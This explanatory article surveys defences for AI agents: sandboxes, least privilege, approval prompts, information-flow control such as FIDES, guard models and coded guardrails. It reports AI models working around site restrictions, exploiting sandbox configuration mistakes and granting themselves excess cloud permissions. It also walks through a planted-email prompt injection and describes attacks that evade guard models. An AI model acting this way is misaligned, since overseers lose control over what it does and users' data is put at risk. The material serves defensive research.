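A sandbox's weak point is often its configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations run inside the company's sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no model that had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find models exploiting configuration mistakes, though none of these compromised an outside system. Many tasks also need an opening in the boundary. For example, an agent that publishes code needs a network connection, which it could also use to leak data.

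Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing records and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A guard model caught the mistake. If Claude's own credentials had allowed it to grant only billing roles, the attempt would have failed even if the guard model had missed it. But the permissions an open-ended task will need are hard to predict.

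Some agent mistakes are easy to reverse. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a check by the guard model because developers can review the edits through version control, which records earlier versions. However, version control cannot restore work that nobody saved to it, and a sent email cannot be undone by restoring a backup. An agent can also damage the version record by overwriting a project's shared history, which the guard model should block under Claude Code's default rules.

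Removing an agent's means of doing something is a stronger safeguard than instructing it not to do it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions by Claude, some on government websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, this is dependable but limiting, because the evaluations can no longer show how a model behaves on live websites.

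### Approval prompts and habit

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. The user supplies the knowledge of the task, so the developer does not need it, but the user has to read the prompt.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

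Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of habit. The testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The guard model blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it would have allowed. Adding their review to the guard model's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

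Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

### Labelling data by trust

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The language model receives these instructions as text alongside the user's request and may follow them. Permissions cannot block an email the attacker wants sent without also blocking emails the user wants to send, because both use the same tool.

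Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and using ordinary code to allow or block actions based on the labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built one such system, FIDES, at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. CaMeL, a related system by Debenedetti and colleagues, has the model write its plan as code.

FIDES gives data two labels. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

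Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their three latest emails and send the summary to Ana, whose address they supply. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. FIDES can handle the request as follows:

1. It labels the user's request as trusted. The controller, a language model, starts with this request and the developer's instructions.
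2. The controller calls the email-reading tool. Code around the tool labels the text of the emails as untrusted and lists their senders and recipients as permitted readers.
3. FIDES stores the text in memory and gives the controller only a variable name, such as "#read_emails_0".
4. The controller asks a second language model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of that variable. FIDES stores the summary under another name and labels it untrusted.
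5. The controller calls the email-sending tool with Ana's address and the name of the summary. Code confirms that the controller chose this action without seeing untrusted text, inserts the summary and sends the message.

The attacker's instruction reaches only the second model. The attacker could spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but cannot choose a tool or an address.

The controller can also open a variable and read the emails itself. FIDES then treats everything the controller proposes as untrusted. If the emails trick the controller into writing to an outside address, the code allows the message only if the recipient is permitted to read it or the decision to send it came from trusted text. Neither is true here, so the code blocks the message. At this point it would also block a legitimate message to Ana if she was not permitted to read the emails.

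Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. In these cases, FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to true or false and show the controller only that answer. An attacker could still make the answer wrong but could not insert an instruction into it.

### Security and utility on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace, with 36 attacker goals. Costa and colleagues ran its attacks against agents based on GPT-4o. An unprotected agent carried out 152 injections. Tool Filter, a form of least privilege in which the model discards tools it predicts it will not need, reduced this to 20, but it cannot help when the user's task and the attack need the same tool. FIDES allowed 21 injections with its label checks off and none with them on. These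 counts exclude attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, such as making the agent praise a tourist destination.

The checks also blocked legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on OpenAI's o1 completed when not under attack. The bottom row shows the share of tasks that can be solved with a sequence of actions that doesn't depend on what the data contain, which is roughly the share FIDES should complete with a perfect model.

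| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84% |
| Label checks without hidden variables | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44% |
| FIDES with label checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 61% |
| Tasks with a fixed sequence | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 75% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered much of the utility lost to the checks, but FIDES still completed 23 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. In the office and travel settings, a better model could close much of the gap by using the variables correctly. In the banking and Slack settings, FIDES was already near its expected limit. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a prompt injection works. The true-or-false restriction might allow some of these tasks, but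 Costa and colleagues did not test it.

The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a data field untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data won't know which fields future attacks will use. If the labels are right, though, rewording the injection doesn't help an attacker, because the code's checks don't depend on the wording.

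Newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks much better on their own. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for the benchmark, reports that the standard ones succeeded less than 10% of the time against an unprotected DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A filter called PIGuard cut this to zero but reduced utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. The generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% on banking tasks.

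General-purpose agents are most useful for open-ended requests, but these requests were more vulnerable to attack than precise ones in AutoDojo's banking tests. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, but only 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the request.

### What people still have to specify

FIDES applies the same code to all four AgentDojo settings and needs no rules for specific tasks such as summarising emails or booking hotels. Someone still has to decide which tools are sensitive, which data to trust and who may receive what.

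Costa and colleagues assigned one of three rules to each of 27 tools. An agent may send money or change a password only if the decision came from trusted text. It may send an email if the decision came from trusted text or if every recipient is already allowed to read the contents (the confidentiality check). It may add people to a calendar event only if both conditions hold. The researchers also made any message containing an untrusted link fail the confidentiality check, because an attacker could use the link to send data out.

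They inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. Trust is also hard to assign. For example, a bank might trust a payment's amount and date but not its description, because the other party wrote the description.

These decisions concern tools and data, so 27 of them covered 97 tasks and would cover many more. Each new tool needs another decision, and a new company may need different labels. Labels also don't determine whether a trusted request is allowed. FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, so it would allow a customer's request for a refund on a flight already taken unless someone also coded a check for that business rule.

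### Influence without copying, and memory

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that existing label tracking misses some ways untrusted text affects an agent. In one example, a poisoned search result tells the agent to submit its findings to an outside server before doing anything else. This changes which tool the agent calls, but the call need not contain any text from the search result.

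The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, looks for such influence by testing whether the agent would have made the same call if the search result had been harmless. On the paper's benchmark of 400 scenarios, its F1 score for detecting flows from untrusted sources to sensitive tools was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines the share of flows found with the share of alarms that were correct.

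This comparison probably understates what FIDES can prevent. Cai and colleagues use it as a detector based on labels and known paths between tools. In Costa and colleagues' design, once the controller reads an untrusted search result, every later call counts as untrusted, even if it copies no text. A rule that allows outside submissions only when the decision to send them is trusted would therefore block this one. NeuroTaint can explain a leak but not stop it, because it examines logs after the event.

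Memory kept between sessions is a more serious gap. An agent may save a confidential forecast on Monday and use it in a report on Thursday. If the software saves the text without its labels, there is no record in the second session of where the forecast came from. NeuroTaint stores the labels with the text, which a system like FIDES could also do. NeuroTaint still needs a policy file that identifies untrusted sources and sensitive tools, although it comes with defaults for common ones.

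### What coding agents ship in 2026

In auto mode, Claude Code uses a guard model in place of most approval prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

Auto mode checks actions according to the damage they could do. The agent can read and search files, and make edits inside the project, without a check. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the guard model unless a narrow rule already allows them. If the guard model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

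The guard model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes these so that the agent cannot persuade the guard model to approve an action and injected text cannot reach it directly. The guard model therefore cannot distinguish a job number the agent found in a database from one it made up. By default, it treats only the code repository in use as trusted. It also checks whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there. FIDES would make this check with labels and code, while auto mode relies on a model's judgment.

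The table gives published error rates for auto mode. The first three rows come from Anthropic, and the last comes from AmPermBench, a benchmark from HKUST and ETH Zurich, as described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Actions tested | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | not applicable | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | not applicable |
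| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not applicable |
| 253 actions from AmPermBench | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The range may be wide because AmPermBench concentrates on the problem behind most of the misses that Anthropic examined. In those cases, the guard model identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. AmPermBench varies how precisely users describe tasks such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs, and how much damage a mistake could cause. Some of the misses on AmPermBench may also be edits inside the project, which never reach the guard model. The 81.0% is therefore a poor estimate for everyday work, but it is a good reason not to give an agent vague instructions on a live server.

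Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time under Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. The test left out both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

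Auto mode contributed little to Claude's result, because the models themselves resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even with permission checks bypassed. Auto-review made a much larger difference to Codex, cutting successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments because the guard model still makes mistakes. If the guard model misses a command that deletes files, a sandbox can still limit the damage to copies of the files.

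## Guard models faced with rules and prompts they were not trained on

Claude Code's guard model applies rules that Anthropic wrote mainly for programming work. A bank that forbids its chatbot from recommending shares needs a guard model that applies the bank's rules.

To build a guard model, developers usually write a list of forbidden categories, such as violence or fraud. They label each example prompt with the categories it falls under, then fine-tune a general-purpose language model to reproduce the labels. At runtime, the guard model receives the list and the text or action to judge, and returns "safe" or "unsafe", often with the category. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma work this way.

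The list is part of the input, so the bank can replace it with its own. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that an organisation could change what its guard model blocks by editing the written policy, without retraining the model. The guard model would then be a general mechanism, and all the domain knowledge would be in a document that a compliance officer could write. This works only if the model's verdict depends on the document. A model trained with the same list in every example may have learned to give the right answers without using it.

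### Finance rules

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, found signs of this problem. They compared guard models with the general-purpose models they were built on, using hazards like those in the guard models' training and 2,333 prompts about financial services. The finance categories included misconduct and the disclosure of confidential information. The table gives F1 scores, which fall with both missed violations and false alarms and reach 1 when there are neither.

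| Model | Familiar rules | Finance rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1, the model underneath | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2, the model underneath | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian (8 billion) | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Granite, the model underneath | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), ordinary guard training | 0.87 | 0.71 |
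| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.83 |

All three large guard models did worse on the finance rules than the models they were built from. Like the students that copied a safe teacher, they had learned behavior that carried over poorly. But when the models also had to name the category of rule that was broken, four of the five guard models that Liu and colleagues tested beat their general-purpose counterparts on finance, so the training still had some value in the new domain.

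Augmented Policy Training changes the list of forbidden categories from one training example to the next. In some examples, a program deletes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If the prompt is harmful, the program keeps at least one category that the prompt violates. In other examples, a language model rewrites the rules so that a permitted prompt becomes forbidden. For instance, a question about which bank's shares to buy is "safe" under the original list but "unsafe" once the language model adds a category for investment advice, so the guard model can get both verdicts right only by reading the list.

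Deleting categories and rewriting rules work best together. Deleting categories raised the small Llama model's finance score from 0.71 to 0.77, and adding the rewritten rules raised it to 0.83. Rewritten rules alone made the model flag every prompt, but its F1 was still 0.67, slightly above Llama Guard's 0.65, so a guard model should not be judged by F1 alone. Repeating the original training examples to match the larger amount of data did not help.

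The one-billion-parameter model therefore matched or beat guard models eight or nine times its size, which matters when a company has to check every message quickly. But it was much worse than two of them at identifying which category of finance rule a prompt violated, with an F1 of 0.39 against 0.53 for Llama Guard and 0.62 for ShieldGemma. Augmented Policy Training also helped a second model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, less. Ordinary guard training lowered that model's finance score from 0.81 to 0.75, and Augmented Policy Training brought it back only to 0.80. Liu and colleagues tested English prompts and did not study agents' actions or deliberate attempts to get around the guard.

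### Eight domains of official rules

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of subjects. They drew more than 1,000 rules from over 150 official documents in eight domains, including law, education, human resources and computer code. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule and similar ones that complied with it.

None of the 19 guard models did well in every domain. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.62 to 0.66 on social-media rules and 0.84 on cybersecurity, but only 0.05 on the EU's AI Act and 0.06 on the EU's data-protection law. The older Llama Guard 2 scored 0.48 and 0.64 on those two laws, so an upgrade can make a guard model much worse in a particular domain. Performance carried over better within domains. Models that did well on rules for messaging platforms also tended to do well on rules for streaming services and online communities.

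These scores are better evidence of what the models' training covered than of whether the models can follow a new rule, because some of the 19, such as OpenAI's moderation service, sort text into fixed categories and do not accept a policy from the user. A company choosing a guard model can still learn from the scores that a good result on social media is no reason to expect a good result on employment law.

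### Whole runs of a web agent

An agent can break a rule without taking any action that looks wrong by itself. If a company allows one cake and a total of $200 per order, a shopping agent can exceed both limits by adding items that are each allowed. *Towards Policy-Compliant Agents* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether guard models detect such violations. It pairs 733 recorded runs on simulated websites with 2,195 rules, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. The guard model receives a rule and a list of the agent's steps, and decides whether the agent broke the rule.

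Seven ready-made safety models, all versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, scored between 42% and 58% on this task, no better than a program that always answered "no violation", which would have scored about 58%. These models are built to detect harmful content, but something harmless, such as a second cake, can still break a rule.

Wen and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on the benchmark and raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 90.1%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and no special training, scored 90.5% but took over ten times as long. The small model also lost little accuracy on a domain left out of its training. To prevent a violation, though, a guard model has to judge a run before it finishes. When runs that ended in a violation were cut short, the small model's accuracy was 91% after one step and 82% after five.

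It may have transferred better than Llama Guard because its training contained thousands of rules, and the same run could violate one rule but be acceptable under another, much as in Augmented Policy Training. But the test was also easier, because all the websites came from one simulated environment and GPT-4o drafted the rules for every domain. A new site had new buttons and pages but the same kinds of rules, whereas a ban on market manipulation requires the model to understand a new concept.

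### Rules that depend on other rules

Company policies usually include rules that have exceptions or apply only under certain conditions. Zhang and colleagues wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, and asked guard models to list exactly which rules the chatbot had broken.

The simplest policies contain about 16 rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29. For example, one condition requires written consent if the user describes the work as research and asks about including location data, so an answer that would otherwise comply becomes a violation. The hardest policies have the same structure but use invented terms, defined in the policy, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud.

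The table shows how often two models got the whole list right. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an open guard model from OpenAI that accepts a policy from the user.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
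| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate GPT-5.5's accuracy on individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. If mistakes are independent, scores of 54.0% on 16 rules and 35.3% on 29 rules both mean that it judged about 96% of individual rules correctly. The extra length alone could therefore explain its lower score on policies with exceptions. Invented terms did lower its accuracy, to about 94% per rule. Some of its mistakes came from matching words without checking who had said them, so it could attribute to the chatbot a claim that the chatbot had only reported as someone else's or denied.

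Exceptions lowered GPT-OSS-Safeguard's accuracy much more, from about 94% to 87% per rule by the same calculation. Checking one rule at a time recovered most of the loss, but this takes about 29 model calls instead of one. A person or program must also do part of the work of specifying the domain again, by attaching the relevant exceptions to each rule beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues did not test how well people do at this task. Language models chose the reference answers by majority vote. Experts who reviewed a sample of these answers agreed with more than 90% of them, so a few of the responses counted as mistakes may be correct.

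### New prompts

A guard model can also fail when the rules stay the same but the prompts change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points.

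The two sets of prompts are not directly comparable, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only ten of the new ones were. A guard model that allows nearly everything gets credit for the harmless prompts in the public set but gets little such credit in the new one. The last two columns below, calculated from Young's totals, correct for this. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

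| Guard model | All public | All new | Harmful public | Harmful new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

The two best models missed a far larger share of the harmful prompts in the new set. Llama Guard's 26-point drop, however, comes almost entirely from the changed mix of harmful and harmless prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Granite Guardian caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and refused about a quarter of the harmless ones, so its small drop is a weak reason to choose it.

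Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts or similar ones. The new prompts were also less openly harmful, and Young expected them to be difficult when he wrote them. He acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these explanations. With only 145 prompts, the scores also have a margin of error of about eight points. The size of the drop matters more than its cause to a company that runs a guard model, because attackers can also write new prompts.

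Two of the guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of judging it. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of its responses and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. Ordinary code around the guard model can contain this failure: if the reply is not a clear verdict, the code discards it and blocks the request.

Kang and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks by adding text meant to mislead five leading guard models to harmful prompts that all five had caught. WildGuard then missed an average of 20% of the prompts, while the five-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 93%. In Young's test, however, Granite Guardian was the more stable of the two. A guard model's record against one kind of adversary is therefore poor evidence of how it will do against another.

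### Generating the rules automatically

If a guard model does better with precise rules for its domain, another model might write those rules. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from documents such as a company handbook. GPT-4o extracts the individual rules and translates them into temporal logic, the notation that RoboGuard uses for robots. It also splits vague rules into smaller ones that a program can check. The system then groups the rules by action, so that a proposal to delete data brings up only the rules about deletion.

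When the agent proposes an action, models use the screen and the history to establish the facts, such as whether the user confirmed a deletion. Code then checks each rule against those facts. Because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, Chen and colleagues give each rule a weight learned from examples rather than automatically blocking any action that breaks a rule. The system blocks an action if the weighted rules make it look sufficiently less safe than doing nothing.

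On recorded runs of web agents, ShieldAgent was about 91% accurate, identified 90.1% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs. Asking GPT-4o about every rule in turn was about 82% accurate, wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of safe runs and took more than twice as long. ShieldAgent helped less when it supervised a live agent, which had to use the feedback to correct its own behaviour. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 23% to 51% on the programming site GitLab and from 68% to 81% on a map site, the best result among six sites.

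*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) needs no handbook and works from three broad aims, which are to protect the integrity, confidentiality and availability of information. One copy of a language model proposes checks for the agent's next action. A second copy removes wrong or redundant checks and carries out the rest, calling a tool if needed. For example, before the agent moves a file, AGrail can check whether the destination already has a file of the same name. It stores useful checks and retrieves them for similar actions.

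With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail stopped every prompt injection in an operating system test and blocked 4.4% of harmless actions. The same model, asked directly whether each action was safe, blocked half of the harmless ones. AGrail was weaker against one type of attack through web pages, which succeeded 28% of the time.

AGrail's stored checks transferred fairly well. On web tasks, it was 94.6% accurate in new domains, compared with 99.1% in familiar ones. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it was 77.8% accurate in new domains and 84.1% in familiar ones, so transfer depends on the model as well as the method. When Luo and colleagues moved the stored checks from web tasks to hospital records, Claude's performance did not fall and GPT-4o's fell by 5.6%. But AGrail added little where people had already written the rules. Given the web rules and one worked example, GPT-4o alone was 99.0% accurate,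 slightly better than AGrail's 98.4% with the same model.

Both systems reduce the work of writing rules, but, as with RoboGuard, a model can still get a rule wrong. Luo and colleagues criticise an earlier policy generator because its language model may misread the task and write rules that are too strict or too loose. AGrail's own checks could have the same problem. In ShieldAgent, if GPT-4o misread the airline's policy as allowing any cancellation within 24 hours of booking, the code would apply the wrong rule to every customer. ShieldAgent could also get the facts wrong, because it may rely on a model's reading of a web page, whereas a coded refund check reads the flown segment from a database. Relying on a model is sometimes unavoidable, because code cannot check a requirement such as politeness.

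An expert can catch a misread rule before anyone relies on it, and correcting drafted rules should take less time than writing them. Chen and colleagues allow for such a review after ShieldAgent extracts its rules. Reviewing AGrail's checks would be harder because it keeps revising them while it runs, so the checks in use may no longer be the ones an expert approved.

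## Coded checks for airline, in-car and medical-records assistants

When a rule is precise and the facts it needs are in a database, engineers can enforce it in ordinary code without a guard model. The check for flown segments before a cancellation works this way. To measure how often this is possible, Hong and colleagues reviewed the rules in existing safety benchmarks, identified which ones code can enforce, and compared agents with and without the resulting checks.

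### Where clear rules exist

Hong and colleagues collected 80 benchmarks from January 2022 to March 2026 that test the safety or security of tool-using language-model agents. They left out robotics, where words like "agent" and "policy" have other meanings.

| Safety instructions to the agent | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 11 | 49 (61%) |
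| Broad goals only | 14 | 5 | 19 (24%) |
| Checkable rules for all tasks | 0 | 5 | 5 (6%) |
| Checkable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 (6%) |
| Total | 55 | 25 | 80 |

Benchmarks that give an agent no safety instructions rely on its common sense. AgentHarm, for example, requires an agent to refuse to forge a passport, but never instructs it to put safety ahead of the user's request. People also disagree about what common sense requires. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent to always ask the user before it shares private information, while MPCI-Bench requires it to decide for itself whether the social setting makes sharing appropriate.

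All five benchmarks with checkable rules for every task test domain-specific agents. If such rules were equally likely in any benchmark, the chance that all five would be among the 25 domain-specific ones would be about 1 in 450. However, four of the five test customer-service agents, so they are hardly independent.

The likely reason is that a domain-specific agent has few tools. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) used 16 rules to cover the six tools that can change an airline assistant's booking database. Someone writing rules can go through six tools one by one and decide when each must not run. A general-purpose agent with a command line has a single tool that can delete files, send data or install software, and nobody can list every harmful command.

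Even so, 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks lack such rules. Hong and colleagues considered writing the missing ones but found that some benchmarks contradict themselves. In CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents on sales software, the agent has to refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but has to answer another question with nearly the same wording, so no single rule fits both. The review also covers only what researchers chose to test, which may differ from practice. For example, an airline has written refund rules even if a benchmark omits them.

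### Six kinds of symbolic guardrail

For the rest of the study, Hong and colleagues used three assistants. The airline assistant comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The in-car voice assistant, from CAR-bench, handles navigation and controls such as fog lights. The third assistant, from MedAgentBench, reads and updates medical records. That benchmark had no safety rules, so the researchers had language models write some.

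They then checked whether any of six kinds of symbolic guardrail could enforce each requirement.

| Guardrail | Example for an airline |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before a cancellation, check that the ticket belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
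| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have the program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of one the model writes |

The next table combines their results with counts from the first version of the study, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (2026). The count of requirements excludes the many sentences in the airline policy that only give information, such as what a customer's profile contains.

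| Assistant | Statements in the policy | Requirements on the agent | Enforceable in code | Enforceable by API validation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) | 34 |
| In-car | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) | 11 |
| Medical | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) | 16 |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) need only simple checks. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow control. Systems like FIDES may still be needed, because a policy about refunds and bookings may not mention prompt injection. The researchers classified the requirements using their own judgement, but they also wrote working code for 82 of the 93.

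### Checking a ticket cancellation

In the ordinary version of the airline's software, the cancellation tool takes only a ticket number. Hong and colleagues' version also takes a user ID, so that code can compare it with the ticket's owner. According to Zhang and colleagues, the airline's policy also requires at least one of four grounds for cancelling. A full check would therefore allow a cancellation only if

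- the user ID matches the ticket's owner,
- the customer has not flown any segment, and
- the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled a segment, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance.

Suppose a customer bought an economy ticket three days ago, without insurance, and has not flown yet. The customer asks for a cancellation and adds that an employee promised one. The check works as follows:

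1. The model proposes a call with the ticket number and the customer's ID.
2. The code fetches the ticket and finds that the IDs match and that every segment is still unused.
3. It tests the four grounds. The booking is 72 hours old, which is over the limit, and the other three are false.
4. It returns an error that names the failed rule, and the cancellation tool never runs.

The employee's promise makes no difference because the code checks only the database. The ownership test is weaker because the agent supplies the user ID. If the model read the owner's ID from the ticket and passed it on, the test would pass no matter who was asking. Taking the ID from the customer's login would prevent this.

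The rule about flown segments is also less settled than it looks. In an older version of the τ²-bench tasks, two reference solutions cancel trips that the customer has partly flown, so Zhang and colleagues removed that condition from their check. Code can enforce either version, but someone at the airline has to decide which one is right.

### Requirements that resist code

Code could not enforce 33 of the 126 requirements. Hong and colleagues found four recurring kinds:

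- **Persona and style.** A medical assistant has to stay neutral and avoid giving medical opinions.
- **No hallucination.** The airline's agent may pass on only information that came from the customer or the tools.
- **Procedure.** The agent has to ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent may not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it".

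The first two concern free text, which a program cannot compare with a database field. The seemingly precise compensation rule still requires someone to decide whether "this delay ruined my holiday" is an explicit request.

Engineers can sometimes replace such a requirement with a stronger or weaker one that code can enforce. They could guarantee the order of questions by splitting the booking between two agents and starting the second only when the first has the customer's details. They could also block the compensation tool until the customer uses the word "compensation", but this rule is crude. It would keep the tool blocked if a customer asked for "something for my trouble" and unlock it if they wrote "I don't want compensation". Guard models can judge the remaining requirements, with the error rates already described.

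### Violations and completed tasks

Hong and colleagues then ran each assistant with and without the coded checks. The assistant had the full policy in its prompt both times, and a language model played the user. In the runs without checks, the same code recorded violations but did not block them.

| Assistant | Model | Violation rate without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks | *p*-value for the change |
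|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| In-car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
| Medical, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured | not measured |

With the checks in place, the violation rate was zero in every row. Utility never fell, but the airline gains could easily be due to chance, since GPT-4o improved by only six tasks out of 50 and GPT-5 by one.

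The medical gain also depends on the baseline. MedAgentBench originally gives the agent two generic tools for sending web requests. Hong and colleagues first replaced these with eight specific tools, which lowered utility from 64% to 59%. Adding the checks then raised it to 67%, which is not significantly better than the original 64% (*p* = 0.27). The specific tools alone cut the violation rate from 39% to 23%.

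The violation rates without checks are somewhat uncertain. When a check needed an argument that the ordinary tool lacks, such as the user ID, the researchers paused the run and asked the model to repeat the call with the extra argument. If the model could not supply it, they counted a violation, although the action may have been allowed. In 10% of its airline runs, GPT-5 did not repeat the same call, so its true violation rate there could be anywhere from 20% to 30%.

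### Why a blocked action can help

Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking actions can increase the number of tasks an agent completes, because the agent learns from the error message which rule it broke and can then try a permitted alternative. They based this on reading transcripts and did not test a check that blocks actions without explaining why.

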